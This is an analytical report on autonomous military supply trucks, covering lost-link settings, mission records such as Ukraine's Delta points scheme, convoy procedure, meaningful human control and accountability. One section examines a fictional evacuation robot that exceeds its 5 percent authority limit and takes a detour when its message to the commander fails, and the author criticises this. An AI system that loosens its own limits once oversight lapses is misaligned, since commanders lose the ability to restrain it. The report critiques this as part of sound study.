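### Four ways to respond to a lost link

Flash said that a robot without autonomy either stops or enters an uncontrolled state when its radio link fails. A self-driving truck has more options, so someone has to choose what it will do.

Civilian companies generally choose to stop the vehicle. A Motional car comes to a controlled stop, and an Aurora (2026) truck that gets no answer to its request for help performs a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the freeway. Stopping is also right for an army truck on a training area where soldiers are walking about, or for one beside a minefield that can no longer determine its position reliably. It is dangerous on a road watched by drones. Turner (2026) writes in *Tactical Communication Survivability in the Hyper-Lethal Battlespace* that in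 Ukraine the enemy can strike a target as little as three minutes after detecting it. Pulling over first, as Aurora's trucks do, could be worse if engineers have cleared mines only from the road itself.

**Wait, then continue.** If a truck loses contact behind a hill on a route that soldiers checked an hour ago, it can wait 30 seconds for the link to return and then drive out of the dead spot. The same rule is dangerous if the supervisor was about to report that the next bridge had collapsed. It can also surprise soldiers who walk up to the truck assuming it is parked. On a link as bad as the one in Eugene's story, a truck that waited 30 seconds at each interruption would stand still for nearly three hours.

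A truck that loses its radio link in a jammed area can return along its own tracks, over ground it has just crossed safely, towards a place where the link worked. On a narrow road with other trucks behind it, though, it would meet them head-on. A truck carrying a casualty away from the front also should not return to where that leg of the trip began.

**Finishing the mission** is the best choice when a unit urgently needs ammunition, the route is clear and everyone expects jamming on the way. It is the worst choice when the unit has withdrawn since the truck left, because the truck may deliver the ammunition to the enemy.

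### Choosing before the truck leaves

All four behaviours can be right on the same trip. A truck might stop if it loses contact near the depot, finish the mission on the exposed stretch, and stop again before a bridge that engineers have not yet checked. The supervisor has to set these responses before departure, because their orders cannot reach the truck once the link has failed. Soldiers beside the truck may still be able to direct it, but only if the supervisor gave them permission in advance.

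The supervisor also has to decide how long the truck can be out of contact before it treats the link as lost. If the limit is one second, the truck travels only 11 metres at 40 km/h before it reacts, but it may halt every time a tree briefly blocks the signal. A 30-second limit would avoid those halts, but the truck would travel 333 metres with nobody able to stop it. Losing the video while commands still get through may call for a different response from losing both.

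Other people need to know the settings too. Suppose contact fails at 14:00 and a recovery team sets out ten minutes later. If the truck was set to stop, it should be close to its last reported position. If it was set to finish the mission at 40 km/h, it could be 6.7 kilometres further on, and the team would be risking their lives to search an empty stretch of road. The receiving unit needs to know whether to expect the truck, drivers behind it need to know whether it might come back towards them, and engineers working on the bridge need to know whether it will stop before it reaches them.

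## Mission records and what they can prove

A recovery team may find a missing truck in a place where none of its lost-link settings would have sent it, such as a field beside the road. To work out how it got there, an investigator needs a record of what the truck sensed, what it planned, and what people told it to do.

### What the record has to contain

An ordinary position log is a list of times and places, sometimes with speed and heading. To reconstruct an event, an investigator also needs:

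- raw sensor data, such as camera pictures and lidar scans
- the software's estimate of the truck's surroundings, including any objects it registered
- the plan the software chose
- the instruction in force, who gave it and when
- the software version and its settings
- every human input, such as a press of the stop button or a spell of remote steering

The position log contains only a small part of the mission record, the truck's estimate of its own position, which may be wrong. Entries in the full record have to share one clock because they come from several computers in the truck and at least one at the supervisor's station. The Pentagon's principle that military AI should be traceable probably means that a supply truck should keep a record like this.

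### A truck in a field at night

Suppose the third follower in a convoy leaves the road at 02:14 and stops in a field, six metres to the right. Its position log has an entry every five seconds. One entry is on the road and the next is in the field. At 30 km/h the truck covers about 42 metres between entries, so the log doesn't show how it left. The leader's log stays on the road, so the follower wasn't copying a swerve. That still leaves at least six explanations:

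1. The truck steered around an obstacle, real or imagined.
2. The planner made an error on a clear road.
3. A soldier nearby ordered the truck off the road.
4. Someone was steering it by remote control.
5. The steering or a tyre failed.
6. The truck had already drifted off the road unnoticed, and its estimated position jumped sideways when the satellite signal came back.

A fuller record would narrow these down:

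| Further item | What it contains in this case | What it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen plan | A path bending six metres to the right, from 02:14:05.1 | Steering or tyre failure, and drift |
| Human inputs | None since 01:50 | Remote control |
| Instruction in force | "Follow the leader", from the sergeant at 01:48 | A soldier's order, if the truck records every order |
| Estimate of surroundings | A solid object 20 metres ahead, at 02:14:05.0 | A planning error on a clear road |
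| Camera picture | A tarpaulin blowing across the road | A solid obstacle |

The condition that every order be recorded matters because a spoken order may leave no trace. Without the camera picture, the unit might send a patrol to find out who had blocked the road, when it only needed to tie down the load on the truck ahead.

The software version doesn't rule out any of the six, but engineers need it to replay the recorded data. If someone has updated the truck since the incident, the new version might drive straight through the tarpaulin, and the engineers could wrongly conclude that the software had not caused the swerve.

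A bad clock could also mislead investigators. If the perception computer's clock is two seconds fast, it records the detection of the tarpaulin at 02:14:07.0, almost two seconds after the truck began to turn. An investigator would think the truck left the road for some other reason and detected the tarpaulin afterwards.

### Thirty thousand missions a month

Ukraine has the largest working system of mission records for ground robots. It is part of Delta, the armed forces' combat software, which gives units a shared digital map. ArmyInform's *DELTA expands* (2026) reports that in two weeks of December 2025, 82 units joined the system and it verified 4,300 supply missions.

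A unit plans a delivery or an evacuation in Delta. After the result is verified, the software writes a report and calculates the unit's points, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Over 9,000 frontline missions in March* (2026). Units can exchange the points for drones, ground robots and jamming equipment in an online shop run by Brave1, the government's defence-technology agency. Mezha's *E-points will now be awarded for ground robot operations* explains that the government extended the points to ground robots to record their missions and encourage their use.

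Ground robots completed 7,511 missions in January 2026 and 31,398 in October, mostly supply runs and evacuations. The total rose every month, according to LB.ua's *Наземні роботи Сил оборони вперше виконали понад 30 тисяч місій за місяць* (2026). Part of the increase may come from more missions being recorded. Between November 2025 and March 2026, the number of units in the ministry's figures rose from 67 to 167, while monthly missions rose from about 2,900 to 9,072, or from roughly 43 to 54 per unit. Many of the new units had presumably just received robots, but some may already have had them and only just started logging their missions.

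The scheme mainly checks that a mission happened. For strikes, units submit at least two supporting videos, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Ukraine turns war into a video game* (2026), and Brave1's specialists check the footage. The ministry's announcements don't specify what counts as proof of a delivery. A video of soldiers unloading crates would be good evidence that the crates arrived, but it wouldn't show why a robot had left the track or stood still for twenty minutes on the way.

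In Mission Control, the part of Delta that handles mission reports, drone crews enter the drone type, launch point, route and task, according to Delo.ua's *Понад 150 тисяч операцій БпЛА в одній системі*. These entries can establish what the crew intended to do, but they don't include the machine's estimate of its surroundings or the plan its software chose.

This probably matters less in Ukraine than elsewhere. Soldiers still drive most of the robots remotely, so an investigator can ask the driver what happened. An army that used the same scheme for self-driving trucks would have no driver to ask.

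Proof of delivery is also valuable in itself because it is harder to fake than a phone call saying that all is well. Asked about such false reports in LB.ua's *Якщо є нагода поповнити запас на позиціях це треба робити* (2026), the deputy commander of Ukraine's 125th Brigade says that they do happen and make supply problems worse. Verified deliveries are also quicker to report, since Mission Control replaced forms that could take a busy unit several hours, according to LB.ua's *Лише за 2 місяці єдину систему управління дронами Mission Control розгорнуто* (2026).

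The published counts don't match. UA.News' *In September, Mission Control recorded more than 1.8 million mission results* (2026) gives nearly 168,000 reports of supply missions by ground robots from March to the end of September. The monthly totals for the same period add up to 124,384, even though they also include evacuations. If the difference consists of reports that failed verification, at least a quarter of the supply reports failed. But some missions may have produced several reports, or the two counts may use different definitions. The ministry doesn't explain the gap.

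The ministry seems to correct its figures. It first gave July's total as 19,969, according to *Defence Forces complete over 100,000 missions using ground drones* (2026), and later as 19,935.

### What the points reward

A unit earns points for each *successful* mission, according to The Kyiv Independent's *Ukraine's ground drones complete over 30,000 missions in record month* (2026). A crew whose robot gets stuck halfway therefore has little to gain from writing a careful report, even though investigators would want that report most.

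A record that lists only successful deliveries can distort comparisons between routes. If a unit sends 50 vehicles down each of two roads, and 45 arrive by one and 25 by the other, the record shows 45 deliveries and 25. Someone reading it later can't tell whether the second road was more dangerous or less used.

Points seem to influence what units do. Officials doubled the reward for killing or seriously wounding a Russian soldier in autumn 2025. In *Over 181,000 drones, UGVs, EW systems and other equipment were supplied* (2026), the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine credits the increase with "measurable improvements". The size of the effect is hard to judge, because Russia was also sending forward more small groups of infantry and fewer vehicles, which would have changed the targets anyway. The government is still using points this way. *Ukraine offers fivefold reward points to military units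 for downing jet drones* (Laichter, 2026) reports that on 4 December 2026 it announced a fivefold reward for shooting down jet-powered drones.

Crews probably have little reason to exaggerate ordinary deliveries. A company in the 30th Brigade told 24 Канал that a supply mission earns about two points on average (*Бойові роботи є, але ресурсів бракує*). Evacuating one wounded soldier earns 70 to 120 points, depending on difficulty, according to dev.ua's *DELTA added planning for ground robot missions*. One evacuation therefore earns about as much as 35 to 60 deliveries, which gives a crew more reason to overstate the difficulty of an evacuation than to invent a supply run.

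The company wants more points for deliveries because the robots are expensive and some missions fail. Viktor Pavlov, an officer in the 3rd Assault Brigade's ground-robot battalion, also considers supply missions undervalued, according to 24 Канал's *Баллы есть*. Raising the reward for successes would help these units buy robots, but it would also widen the difference in points between reporting a success and reporting a failure. Awarding about a point for a failed mission with a complete log would narrow that difference, and few crews would throw away a $10,000 robot to earn it.

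### Storage, capture and silence

A full record takes up a lot of space, mostly because of raw sensor data. If a truck's cameras and lidar together produce 100 megabits per second, which is a rough guess, they fill 45 gigabytes an hour. A company of 60 trucks driving ten hours a day would produce 27 terabytes a day. Plans, instructions and human inputs take up far less space, so a truck can keep those for the whole trip and save raw sensor data only around unusual events. But it is difficult to decide what counts as unusual. A recorder that reacts only to collisions and hard braking would have missed the truck that steered gently into the field.

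A supply vehicle may also never return from its mission. Ukrainian forces destroyed or disabled 4,073 Russian ground robots between January and 23 November 2026, about 12 a day, according to Fraza's *Українські військові уразили понад 4000 російських наземних роботів* (2026). In many of those cases, any log stored only on the robot was probably lost with it.

If the enemy captures a truck intact, its log could reveal routes, delivery points and pictures of the unit's positions. Encryption reduces this risk. The truck can carry a key that only encrypts new entries, while the key that decrypts them stays at the depot. Automatically erasing the log upon capture would also protect the routes, but it would destroy the evidence, and an ordinary crash might trigger the erasure by mistake.

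Sending a copy during the trip protects the record from both dangers, but the transmission may help the enemy find the truck. The link is also too slow to send everything. One hour of the sensor data in this example would take ten hours to send at 10 megabits per second, the speed a Ukrainian robot may get from a satellite terminal. The truck could send only plans and instructions, in short bursts. Under radio silence it can't send even those, so the only copy is on board when the truck is most likely to be close to the enemy.

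Even if the log survives, the army may be unable to read it without the vendor's software. It would then have to send its evidence to the company whose product may have caused the accident. *Automated Driving System Data Logger* (2021), a recommended practice from the engineering standards body SAE, sets out a common record format and a minimum set of data for civilian vehicles. It notes that without a human driver, the driving system could provide the only account of a collision. An army could require a similar format in its contracts. It should also ask for protection against tampering, which *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*, a summary from the British transport-research company TRL, lists among the aims for civilian recorders.

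Someone then has to read the logs. Mission Control received more than 1.8 million records in September 2026, or about 60,000 a day. At one minute per record, reading each day's records would take 125 people working eight-hour shifts. Delta also carries more than 75,000 video streams a day, according to *The DELTA combat system records more than 6,600 enemy targets hit* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026).

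Random checks are more realistic. Checking one percent of October's ground-robot missions would mean reviewing about ten a day, and two people could spend an hour or more on each mission. But the checks wouldn't reveal much about failures unless crews also logged failed missions.

### Recorders in civilian vehicles

Civilian rules leave out different data. The UN rule on event data recorders for cars and vans, which EUR-Lex reproduces, excludes location, information about the driver, and the date and time of the event. An investigator can learn how a car moved in the seconds around a crash, but not where or when it happened, which is almost the reverse of what a position log shows. These exclusions presumably protect privacy, and an army has much less reason to make them for a supply truck.

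On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a page on the regulation-tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, shows that it covers trucks as well as cars.

GlobalAutoRegs' *Event Data Recorders/Data Storage Systems for Automated Driving* (2026) reports that experts working on the recording rules had agreed that camera images should be mandatory from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, and had approved definitions for the objects a vehicle detects. For the truck in the field, fourteen seconds of images and a list of detected objects would probably be enough to identify the tarpaulin, if something triggered the recorder. They would be much less useful if a corporal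 had ordered the truck off the road twenty minutes earlier.

The civilian rules are weak on human instructions more generally. GlobalAutoRegs lists remote assistance among the subjects that the first version of the regulation doesn't address, and data storage among those that need improvement. The lack of rules on human instructions matters more for an army, because a supervisor, a corporal and a military policeman may all direct the same truck within an hour. The experts also hadn't settled whether the data needs fire-resistant storage, which an army would want in a truck carrying ammunition.

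## Convoy procedure, mission command and who answers for the machine

Convoy procedure is useful earlier than a mission record, which helps an investigator after something has gone wrong. Before the trucks leave, the unit decides where each one should be at what time and who may change the plan, so a truck in the wrong place is easy to notice.

The US Army's main public manual on truck operations, ATP 4-11, *Army Motor Transport Operations*, defines a convoy as a group of vehicles travelling from the same origin to a common destination under a single commander. It doesn't describe battle drills, the practised responses to an attack. Those are in a restricted manual that four American services share, ALSSA's *Multi-Service Tactics, Techniques, and Procedures for Tactical Convoy Operations* (2021).

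The table gives a judgement on how well the main procedures carry over to trucks with nobody aboard. ("Contact" means meeting the enemy.)

| Procedure | What the convoy gains | Does it carry over? |
|---|---|---|
| Named convoy commander | One person whose orders settle where the trucks go | Yes, if the trucks' permission settings match |
| March order | A known place in the column for every vehicle | Yes, if the display shows which truck is following which |
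| Route and checkpoints | Places and times to compare with each truck's progress | Yes |
| Reporting points | A message from each fixed place, and a warning if none comes | Partly: a truck can report its position, but probably not that a village looks strangely empty |
| Rehearsal | Drivers who know what they and the others will do | Partly: it teaches the soldiers but not the truck |
| Actions on a halt or contact | A response that begins without waiting for orders | Poorly, if the response needs people on the spot |
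| Back-brief | Evidence that a subordinate has understood the order | Partly: software can repeat an order without interpreting it correctly |

Johnson and colleagues reported in 2021 that a field team at the Fort Polk trials had collected data on how ATP 4-11 would have to change for uncrewed trucks and whether soldiers would need new kinds of training. The Army does not appear to have published a resulting change. The shared manual's current edition went to the services for approval in September 2020, the month the trials began, so it almost certainly omits their lessons. A draft of the next edition has been awaiting publication since November 2025. ALSSA, which produces the manual, lists drones, roadside bombs and armed escort trucks among its subjects, but not uncrewed supply trucks.

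### Speeds, gaps and checkpoints

*Delivery of Healthcare Resources Using Autonomous Ground Vehicle Convoy Systems* (Cheung, Mohammadi and colleagues, 2021) derives seven requirements for autonomous convoys from ATP 4-11 and two Army training publications. The vehicles must be able to reach a specified point and return. The commander must be able to set the convoy's speed, the gap between vehicles, the time between groups of vehicles, and a maximum speed for trucks that are catching up. The convoy must also be able to finish its route if a vehicle drops out.

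Software can follow most of these rules easily. For example, the Army's manual for drivers suggests a gap in yards of twice the speed in miles per hour, though the commander can change the multiplier. At 25 mph, the gap is 50 yards (46 metres). Doubling the speed gives a gap of about 4.1 seconds at any speed, which software can probably keep more steadily than a tired driver.

All seven requirements concern movement, and none specifies what a truck must report or how it should recognise the commander's orders. This is reasonable for a study of how convoys control their speed and steering, but an army that wrote a contract from this list alone could get trucks that keep their spacing but send the supervisor no information.

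Checkpoints would help a supervisor track a truck using little data. If they are 5 kilometres apart, a truck travelling at 40 km/h reaches one every 7.5 minutes and can report it in a few characters. When a report is two minutes late, the supervisor knows that something may be wrong and roughly which stretch of road to search. If a soldier at the checkpoint also reports the truck passing, the supervisor has a position that doesn't depend on the truck's own estimate, which may have drifted. However, an enemy who detects transmissions from the same places could learn the route.

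### Halts, accidents and ambushes

According to Cheung and colleagues, under ATP 4-11 only a vehicle that has an accident and the one immediately behind it should stop, while the others continue if they can. If the third truck crashes and the fourth stops behind it, the fifth has to leave the leader's recorded path to get past them. This may be dangerous if engineers have cleared mines from only a narrow strip.

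The rule also loses much of its value if the fourth truck has no driver. A driver who stops behind a crash can give first aid, put out a fire or warn the commander that the road is mined, whereas a driverless truck may be able to send a picture at most.

One solution is to keep a crew at the back of the convoy. Convoys traditionally have a trail party that deals with breakdowns and casualties and prevents straggling. US Army Europe's rules require each march unit (a group of up to 25 vehicles) to have its own trail vehicle because of the distances involved. That vehicle may not carry ammunition or fuel. The US Army's *Autonomous Vehicles* gives the example of a 20-vehicle convoy that needs two soldiers instead of 40. Adding a two-person trail crew would raise the number to four, still 90 percent fewer than 40, and someone could reach a stopped truck without the lead vehicle turning around.

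Ambushes are harder to handle. The Army trains drivers to speed up in a "kill zone", the stretch of road under attack. If the convoy speeds up from 20 to 40 mph under the usual gap rule, each truck spends half as long in the zone, but the gaps between trucks double. With 10-metre trucks, the last of nine followers passes any given point 42 seconds after the leader at 40 mph, compared with 47 seconds at 20 mph. Human drivers might close up without being told. For automated followers, the commander needs a single command that changes both speed and spacing, or a setting that does so when the leader reports an attack.

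The U.S. Marine Corps' *Motorized Convoy Operations*, a course for new officers, teaches "immediate action drills" together with the commander's intent, key personnel and communications. It also covers pre-departure checks and inspections. For an uncrewed truck, those checks should include the software version, who may give it orders, and what it will do if it loses contact. A soldier who inspects only the tyres, fuel and load could send out a truck with outdated settings.

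Restarting after a long halt also takes work. According to a military training checklist hosted by CUNY New Media Lab, a convoy commander restarting a march after decontamination sets a new starting point and times, reschedules the checkpoints with headquarters, and gives new instructions to every part of the convoy. Sending these instructions to uncrewed trucks takes seconds, but the commander has to know that every truck received them, because a truck that missed the message might follow the old route.

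### Briefings before departure

Madison and colleagues distinguish the back-brief from a *confirmation brief*, in which subordinates restate the mission, the commander's intent and their own tasks. In the back-brief, they explain in more detail how they will carry out the mission, including routes, timings, risks and any extra resources they need.

A back-brief works because people find it hard to explain a detailed plan without understanding the order. It is weaker evidence of understanding when software gives it, because a language model might write an excellent summary while a separate route planner uses the wrong destination. The back-brief should therefore show the planner's actual route and limits along with any written description of them.

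Before departure, the supervisor can test the planning software on a simulated problem, such as a tree blocking the track when the detour would add 7 percent to the journey and the radio is dead. The test runs the same software that will make the decision on the road, which is an advantage over asking a lieutenant, who could only predict what they would do. But a simulation covers only the problems someone thought to include, and it may represent the ground badly.

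The soldiers still need to brief each other. Madison and colleagues describe the 2003 battle of Nasiriyah in Iraq, where units relied on radio instead of face-to-face briefings and an American A-10 aircraft attacked US Marines by mistake. On a supply run, an accurate briefing from the truck to its supervisor won't help an engineer on the route who hasn't been told about the mission.

### Meaningful human control

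Procedures can make a truck more predictable, but they don't establish how much human oversight is enough. One answer, from the debate about autonomous weapons, is *meaningful human control*. Madison and colleagues describe two premises behind it: a machine should not apply force without any human control, and a person who presses a button in response to a computer's prompt, without understanding the situation, isn't exercising enough control.

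Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in *Meaningful Human Command*, find four common elements in definitions of the idea:

- Operators have the training and information they need to make informed decisions.
- They can intervene, and have enough time to do so.
- Designers and testers have made the system predictable and reliable.
- Somebody is accountable at each stage, from design to retirement.

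These tests are useful for a supply truck even though it isn't a weapon. The supervisor of the truck that mistook a shadow for a ditch lacks the necessary information. The lead crew in the crater example has a stop button but only about one second to use it, so the crew's control over that danger is mostly nominal.

Hepworth and colleagues think that constant human oversight is poorly suited to military operations. It requires a constant radio link, which the enemy will try to cut, and waiting for a person gives up some of the speed that makes autonomy useful. Armies also already hold people responsible through a system in which commanders delegate decisions to subordinates they cannot watch all the time.

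### Command through intent

Their alternative, *meaningful human command*, is based on mission command, in which the superior states the purpose and limits of a mission and the subordinate chooses how to carry it out. The idea goes back to the Prussian army's *Auftragstaktik*. Australian doctrine, which Hepworth and colleagues use, describes the commander's intent as a clear statement of the purpose, method and desired end state. A subordinate who loses contact can use this statement to make decisions the original orders didn't cover.

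The machine would do the same within limits that people have tested and approved. A commander might order a truck to get water to a company before dark and stay off the main road, but let the truck choose the track. Hepworth and colleagues credit Devitt with introducing the term in 2023. Devitt's version relies on instructions given in advance, modelled on the directives patients write in case they later cannot make medical decisions.

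The two accounts are closer than they may seem. Hepworth and colleagues accept that humans can control a vehicle without driving it remotely, and their proposal also needs tested software, trained soldiers and clear accountability. Madison and colleagues note that proposals for meaningful human control range from direct oversight to limits programmed beforehand.

The main disagreement is about vehicles that operators cannot contact. If operators must be able to intervene, an army should not send an autonomous truck into a valley where it expects jamming. Under meaningful human command, it may be enough that the commander decided in advance what the truck could do there. This standard is much more practical near the front, but it depends heavily on how well the commander's limits work when the link fails.

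### The evacuation robot and the 5 percent limit

Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional story. A soldier is badly wounded and needs surgery, but air defences make it too dangerous to send an aircraft, so the commander uses an autonomous UGV. The vehicle offers three routes: a fast one over open ground, a partly covered one through trees, and a well-hidden one that is steep and slow. The commander chooses the second and tells it to put concealment ahead of speed.

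The commander also orders the robot to "notify me with a recommendation" if a deviation from the route will add more than 5 percent to the expected travel time. The robot gives a back-brief and leaves. When it detects that it is raising too much dust, it slows down, adding 2 to 3 percent to the travel time, and informs the commander.

Then a fallen tree blocks the track, and the detour will add 7 percent. The robot sends a message, detects that it has not got through, and takes the detour anyway. Contact returns partway through the detour, and the commander replies, "Detour approved". Hepworth and colleagues present this as mission command working much as it would between humans.

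There is a good case for that view. The mission was meant to save a life, and a human driver might well have made the same choice. Australian doctrine treats initiative as a duty. On a journey planned to take an hour, the detour would add 4.2 minutes, only 1.2 minutes over the limit. Driving 200 metres back at 10 km/h to regain contact and then returning would have added another 2.4 minutes, raising the delay from 7 to 11 percent.

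The wording of the order also supports the case for the robot, because it requires notice and a recommendation but doesn't explicitly require the robot to wait for approval. *Auftragstaktik*, or mission command, may even favour leaving that requirement out. *The Impact Of Artificial Intelligence On The Military Decision-Making Process* argues that mission command should centralise only the intent and leave subordinates to act as autonomously as possible.

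But Hepworth and colleagues treat the 5 percent as a limit on the robot's authority, calling it the "allowable limit" and describing the robot as seeking guidance for actions beyond its approved bounds. When its message to the commander fails, the robot relaxes its own constraints. The limit therefore holds only while the commander is in contact and could veto the detour anyway, and it no longer applies when the commander has no other way to restrain the robot.

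If the limits on a truck's route loosen when it loses contact, an enemy could jam its signal so that it is allowed to leave the road. The commander may also have information that the truck lacks, such as that friendly engineers mined the detour that morning or that artillery is about to fire on it. A 7 percent delay is minor compared with either danger.

The later approval is weak evidence that the decision was right, because the robot was already on the detour and refusing would have meant turning it round and losing more time. The story's good ending was also the writers' choice. If the robot had made the same decision on the same information and hit a mine, few people would call it a good example of disciplined initiative.

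The urgency is also less clear than it first seems, because the medical request called for immediate surgery but the robot's failed message reported that the casualty was stable. Hepworth and colleagues don't make clear whether the 7 percent includes the 2 to 3 percent already lost to the dust. If it doesn't, the total delay is 9 to 10 percent. A commander could reasonably expect the limit to cover the whole journey, but a robot that checks each deviation separately could make ten detours of 4 percent without reaching it.

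Going ahead was probably the best choice for the wounded soldier, but the commander could not have predicted it from the order. A better order would have been: "Ask me before adding more than 5 percent in total. If I don't answer within a minute, you may go up to 10 percent on ground we have checked. Beyond that, hide and wait." The robot could then have taken the same detour with the commander's authority, if the ground had been checked and the total stayed within 10 percent.

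Commanders under fire won't have time to write such rules for every mission, so the army would need defaults. An evacuation might allow more time without contact, while a routine water delivery might require the truck to wait. The supervisor should see the default before departure and be able to change it. Some situations will still fall outside the rules, and a truck that always hides in those cases will sometimes fail a mission that a good driver would have completed.

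### What replaces mutual trust

Mission command depends on trust in both directions. A commander trusts a lieutenant's competence, and the lieutenant trusts the commander to support reasonable decisions that turn out badly. This makes the lieutenant more willing to take risks and to report mistakes.

Hepworth and colleagues accept that machines cannot share this trust. Robert Bunker reached the same conclusion in a 2020 assessment, and gave mixed verdicts on whether machines could manage shared understanding, commander's intent, mission orders and disciplined initiative. Hepworth and colleagues raise all four to "yes", but limit shared understanding to "functional confidence" and initiative to bounded functions. They cite recent progress in AI, but also rely on the evacuation story. That story helps identify what a robot would need to do, but is not evidence that a robot can do it.

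One proposal would replace mutual trust with the commander's one-way confidence in the machine. That confidence would come from testing and certification for the type of mission, clear limits, and reports that let people check what the machine is doing. Some of what trust does between people is unnecessary here. A truck has no motive to hide a mistake, as a soldier protecting a career might, but its software may fail to detect the mistake.

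The replacement is weakest in unfamiliar situations. A commander who has worked with a lieutenant for a year has some idea of how the lieutenant will handle a problem new to both of them. A certificate is good evidence only for conditions similar to the tests. According to the paper, the evacuation robot makes its most important decision when events have gone beyond the original mission parameters. That is when the commander most needs confidence in the robot, and testing is likely to provide the least evidence about such situations.

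Soldiers may also become confident for the wrong reasons. Hepworth and colleagues imagine an autonomous supply vehicle that keeps following a platoon sergeant because a quirk in its training makes it favour familiar data when it chooses which beacon to follow. The platoon might decide that the vehicle has bonded with the sergeant and treat it like a military dog. Hepworth and colleagues call the example benign, but it would be much less so if the vehicle were full of ammunition and followed the sergeant crawling forward to look at an enemy position.

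Experience with the real machines should help. Modern War Institute's *Autonomous Ground Vehicles and the Sustainment Problem*, by Marc Dibernardo and Dave Rowland, describes the four Overland AI vehicles that carried supplies for a brigade of the 82nd Airborne Division at Fort Polk. They made more than 50 autonomous runs, several longer than 9 kilometres. In one case, recovering bundles of supplies took eight hours instead of 24. Soldiers quickly learned to operate the vehicles, and demand grew as more people saw them work.

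This is good evidence that soldiers came to find the vehicles useful, but much weaker evidence about rare failures. Even after 50 perfect runs, one could be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate on similar runs was below about 6 percent. Demand may also have grown more because the vehicles saved time than because they were reliable. Dibernardo is the senior enlisted soldier of the brigade's support battalion, so he knows the work well but is not an independent evaluator.

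### Training brigades to command many machines

Rowland, a retired colonel, and Brian Hester, a retired command sergeant major, take the argument further in an analysis dated 29 September 2026. According to Military Times, they argue that autonomy will matter most when a brigade has enough systems on enough different missions to change how the whole brigade fights. This can't happen if every vehicle needs a soldier controlling it continuously.

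They describe four stages in which soldiers first operate individual systems, then supervise several at once, then coordinate mixed teams of crewed and uncrewed vehicles, and eventually command autonomous formations through mission command. Brigades should start training with large numbers of systems at their home bases before the technology is perfect. They could then find failures and improve their tactics before going to the Army's large combat training centres.

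The Army still seems to be mostly at the first stage. Inside Unmanned Systems' *The Army Is Building Its Autonomy Enterprise From the Integration Up* cites an official who described uncrewed systems as operating "one-to-one", without a network or common control. Some experiments have gone further. DVIDS's *75th Field Artillery Brigade Leads Continuous Transformation at Project Convergence* describes soldiers in one crewed vehicle directing two robotic followers, a rocket launcher and an ammunition resupply vehicle. The crew made all the tactical decisions. A major in the battalion said section chiefs could "theoretically" supervise several launchers this way.

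Rowland and Hester are probably right that small trials will miss important problems. With four vehicles, a brigade can give each one an attentive operator and work around its faults. With 20, several may need help at once, two units may want the same vehicle, and a software fault may stop all of them. Dibernardo and Rowland make a similar point about numbers and add that the Army has yet to decide who will operate and train on the vehicles, whether this is a specialist job or an extra duty, and who will fix the software or recover a vehicle that breaks down near the front.

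Training with larger numbers could also teach bad habits. If exercises always have a good radio link, soldiers will learn to rely on correcting the vehicles en route and may write vague orders. Trainers should sometimes cut the link without warning, then compare what each vehicle did with what its commander had expected. How often the two differed would be a better measure of readiness for mission command than the number of successful deliveries.

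Rowland and Hester themselves warn against reading too much into current successes. Ukraine's mostly remote-controlled ground robots show the value of moving dangerous work to machines, but not that autonomous formations are ready for combat. Meanwhile, Adam Telle, the acting Army secretary, ordered the creation of a Futures and Autonomous Systems Command on 1 October 2026. It is to bring autonomy into supply and training units as well as combat units.

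### Who is answerable

Suppose a sergeant is supervising four trucks on a road through a minefield. One of them drifts a metre outside the cleared strip and sets off a mine, killing an engineer. The sergeant's screen had shown the truck exactly on its path, because the map used the truck's own wrong estimate of its position. Investigators later find a lidar reading in the log that revealed the error 40 seconds before the explosion but never appeared on the screen.

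The sergeant is easy to blame, as the named supervisor and the last person who could have pressed stop. But the sergeant had no reason to press it during the 40 seconds available, even if that looks like plenty of time to someone who has read the whole log. Madison and colleagues warn about this arrangement in AI-supported command more generally, where people supervise a machine's outputs without enough understanding or any meaningful ability to intervene. A human on the loop can then be blamed for the outcome without having had much control over it.

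Some writers worry that autonomous weapons will leave an "accountability gap", with nobody properly responsible for what the machine does. Hepworth and colleagues reply that people make a chain of decisions before any such system goes into use, so there is always a chain of responsibility as well. In the minefield case, it might include:

| Decision before the trip | Who might have made it |
|---|---|
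| To plot only the truck's own position estimate | The vendor's designers |
| To accept that display | The Army's buyers and testers |
| To use trucks that can drift on a mined road | The officer who approved the mission |
| To give one sergeant four trucks and a radio to answer | The company commander |
| To ignore earlier reports of drift, if there were any | Whoever received them |

This is a good answer to the claim that nobody is responsible, but it gives less assurance that the right people will answer for their decisions. The designers may have met the contract, the testers followed the test plan, and the officer relied on the test results. Each decision could look reasonable even though together they left the sergeant unable to detect the danger. The people who made the earliest decisions are also harder to find than the sergeant, and some work for a company outside the military chain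 of command.

Hepworth and colleagues want accountability to rest more on a unit's whole system of controls than on one person's ability to override the machine. That should encourage an army to fix the display instead of just replacing the sergeant. However, a court-martial tries individuals, so the army still has to decide what each person was responsible for. It would help to record who approved the display, the route and the number of trucks per supervisor before the trip, before anyone knows who might be blamed.

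The elements of meaningful human control provide a fair test for the supervisor: whether the sergeant had the information, the training to understand it, enough time, and a control that worked. The sergeant should answer for ignoring a clear drift warning that was on the screen for 40 seconds, or for having switched the warnings off. If the sergeant was busy steering another truck around a crater, more of the responsibility belongs to whoever assigned the workload, unless the sergeant could have halted the convoy first.

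Under mission command, the commander also answers for the limits in the order. If the evacuation robot had hit a mine on its detour, the commander would have been accountable for a choice they had not made and could not veto. A rule for what to do without contact would at least have let the commander choose how much risk the robot could take. That is a fairer basis for responsibility, and it gives the commander a strong reason to think about the rule beforehand.

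Hepworth and colleagues also suggest that a machine could split its mission into parts and delegate them to other machines. For example, a lead truck might send two others down a side road. The record would then need to link that instruction to the human order behind it, or an investigator could trace the decision only as far as the lead truck. Hepworth and colleagues would also give robots the equivalent of a rank, to indicate what they are suited to do and how information should flow. Soldiers might find this convenient, but a rank could also suggest that a robot can take responsibility, even though punishment would mean nothing to it.

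To judge the sergeant fairly, investigators also need to know what was on the screen. The truck's log isn't enough, because a warning it sent may have arrived late or been hidden behind another window. The supervisor's station should therefore record what it displays and the time of each alert and button press. In the minefield case, that record would show four trucks on their paths and no warning, which is strong evidence in the sergeant's favour and a good reason to question whoever approved the display.

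## Policy and safety testing before vehicles reach troops

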